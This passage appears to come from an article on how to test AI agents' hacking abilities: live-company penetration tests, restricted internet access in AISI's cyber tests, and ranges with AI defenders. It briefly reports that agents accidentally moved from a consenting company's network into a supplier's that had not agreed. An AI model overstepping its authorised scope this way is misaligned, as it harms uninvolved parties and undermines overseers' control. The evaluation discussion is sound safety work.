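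The most realistic test would be to have AI agents attack the live systems of companies that consent to it. AISI said in April that it would track how AI-assisted penetration tests perform on real systems, but this means relying on results that security firms choose to share. Running its own tests would be risky. An agent might delete records, or move from the company's network into that of a supplier that hadn't agreed to the test, as models did by accident this summer. AISI has restricted internet access in its cyber tests for this reason, but a test on a live company would need some access. Companies that volunteer are also unlikely to be typical, because they are probably confident in their defences, perhaps with good reason.

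Testers would also have to finish any such test quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a two-year programme would produce results about models that nobody used any more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest putting AI defenders into the ranges, so that the defence improves along with the attack and the test stays difficult. But the same success rate would then mean different things in different years, because the defenders would have changed. Testers would need to keep some networks unchanged and secret to see whether the attackers had improved.
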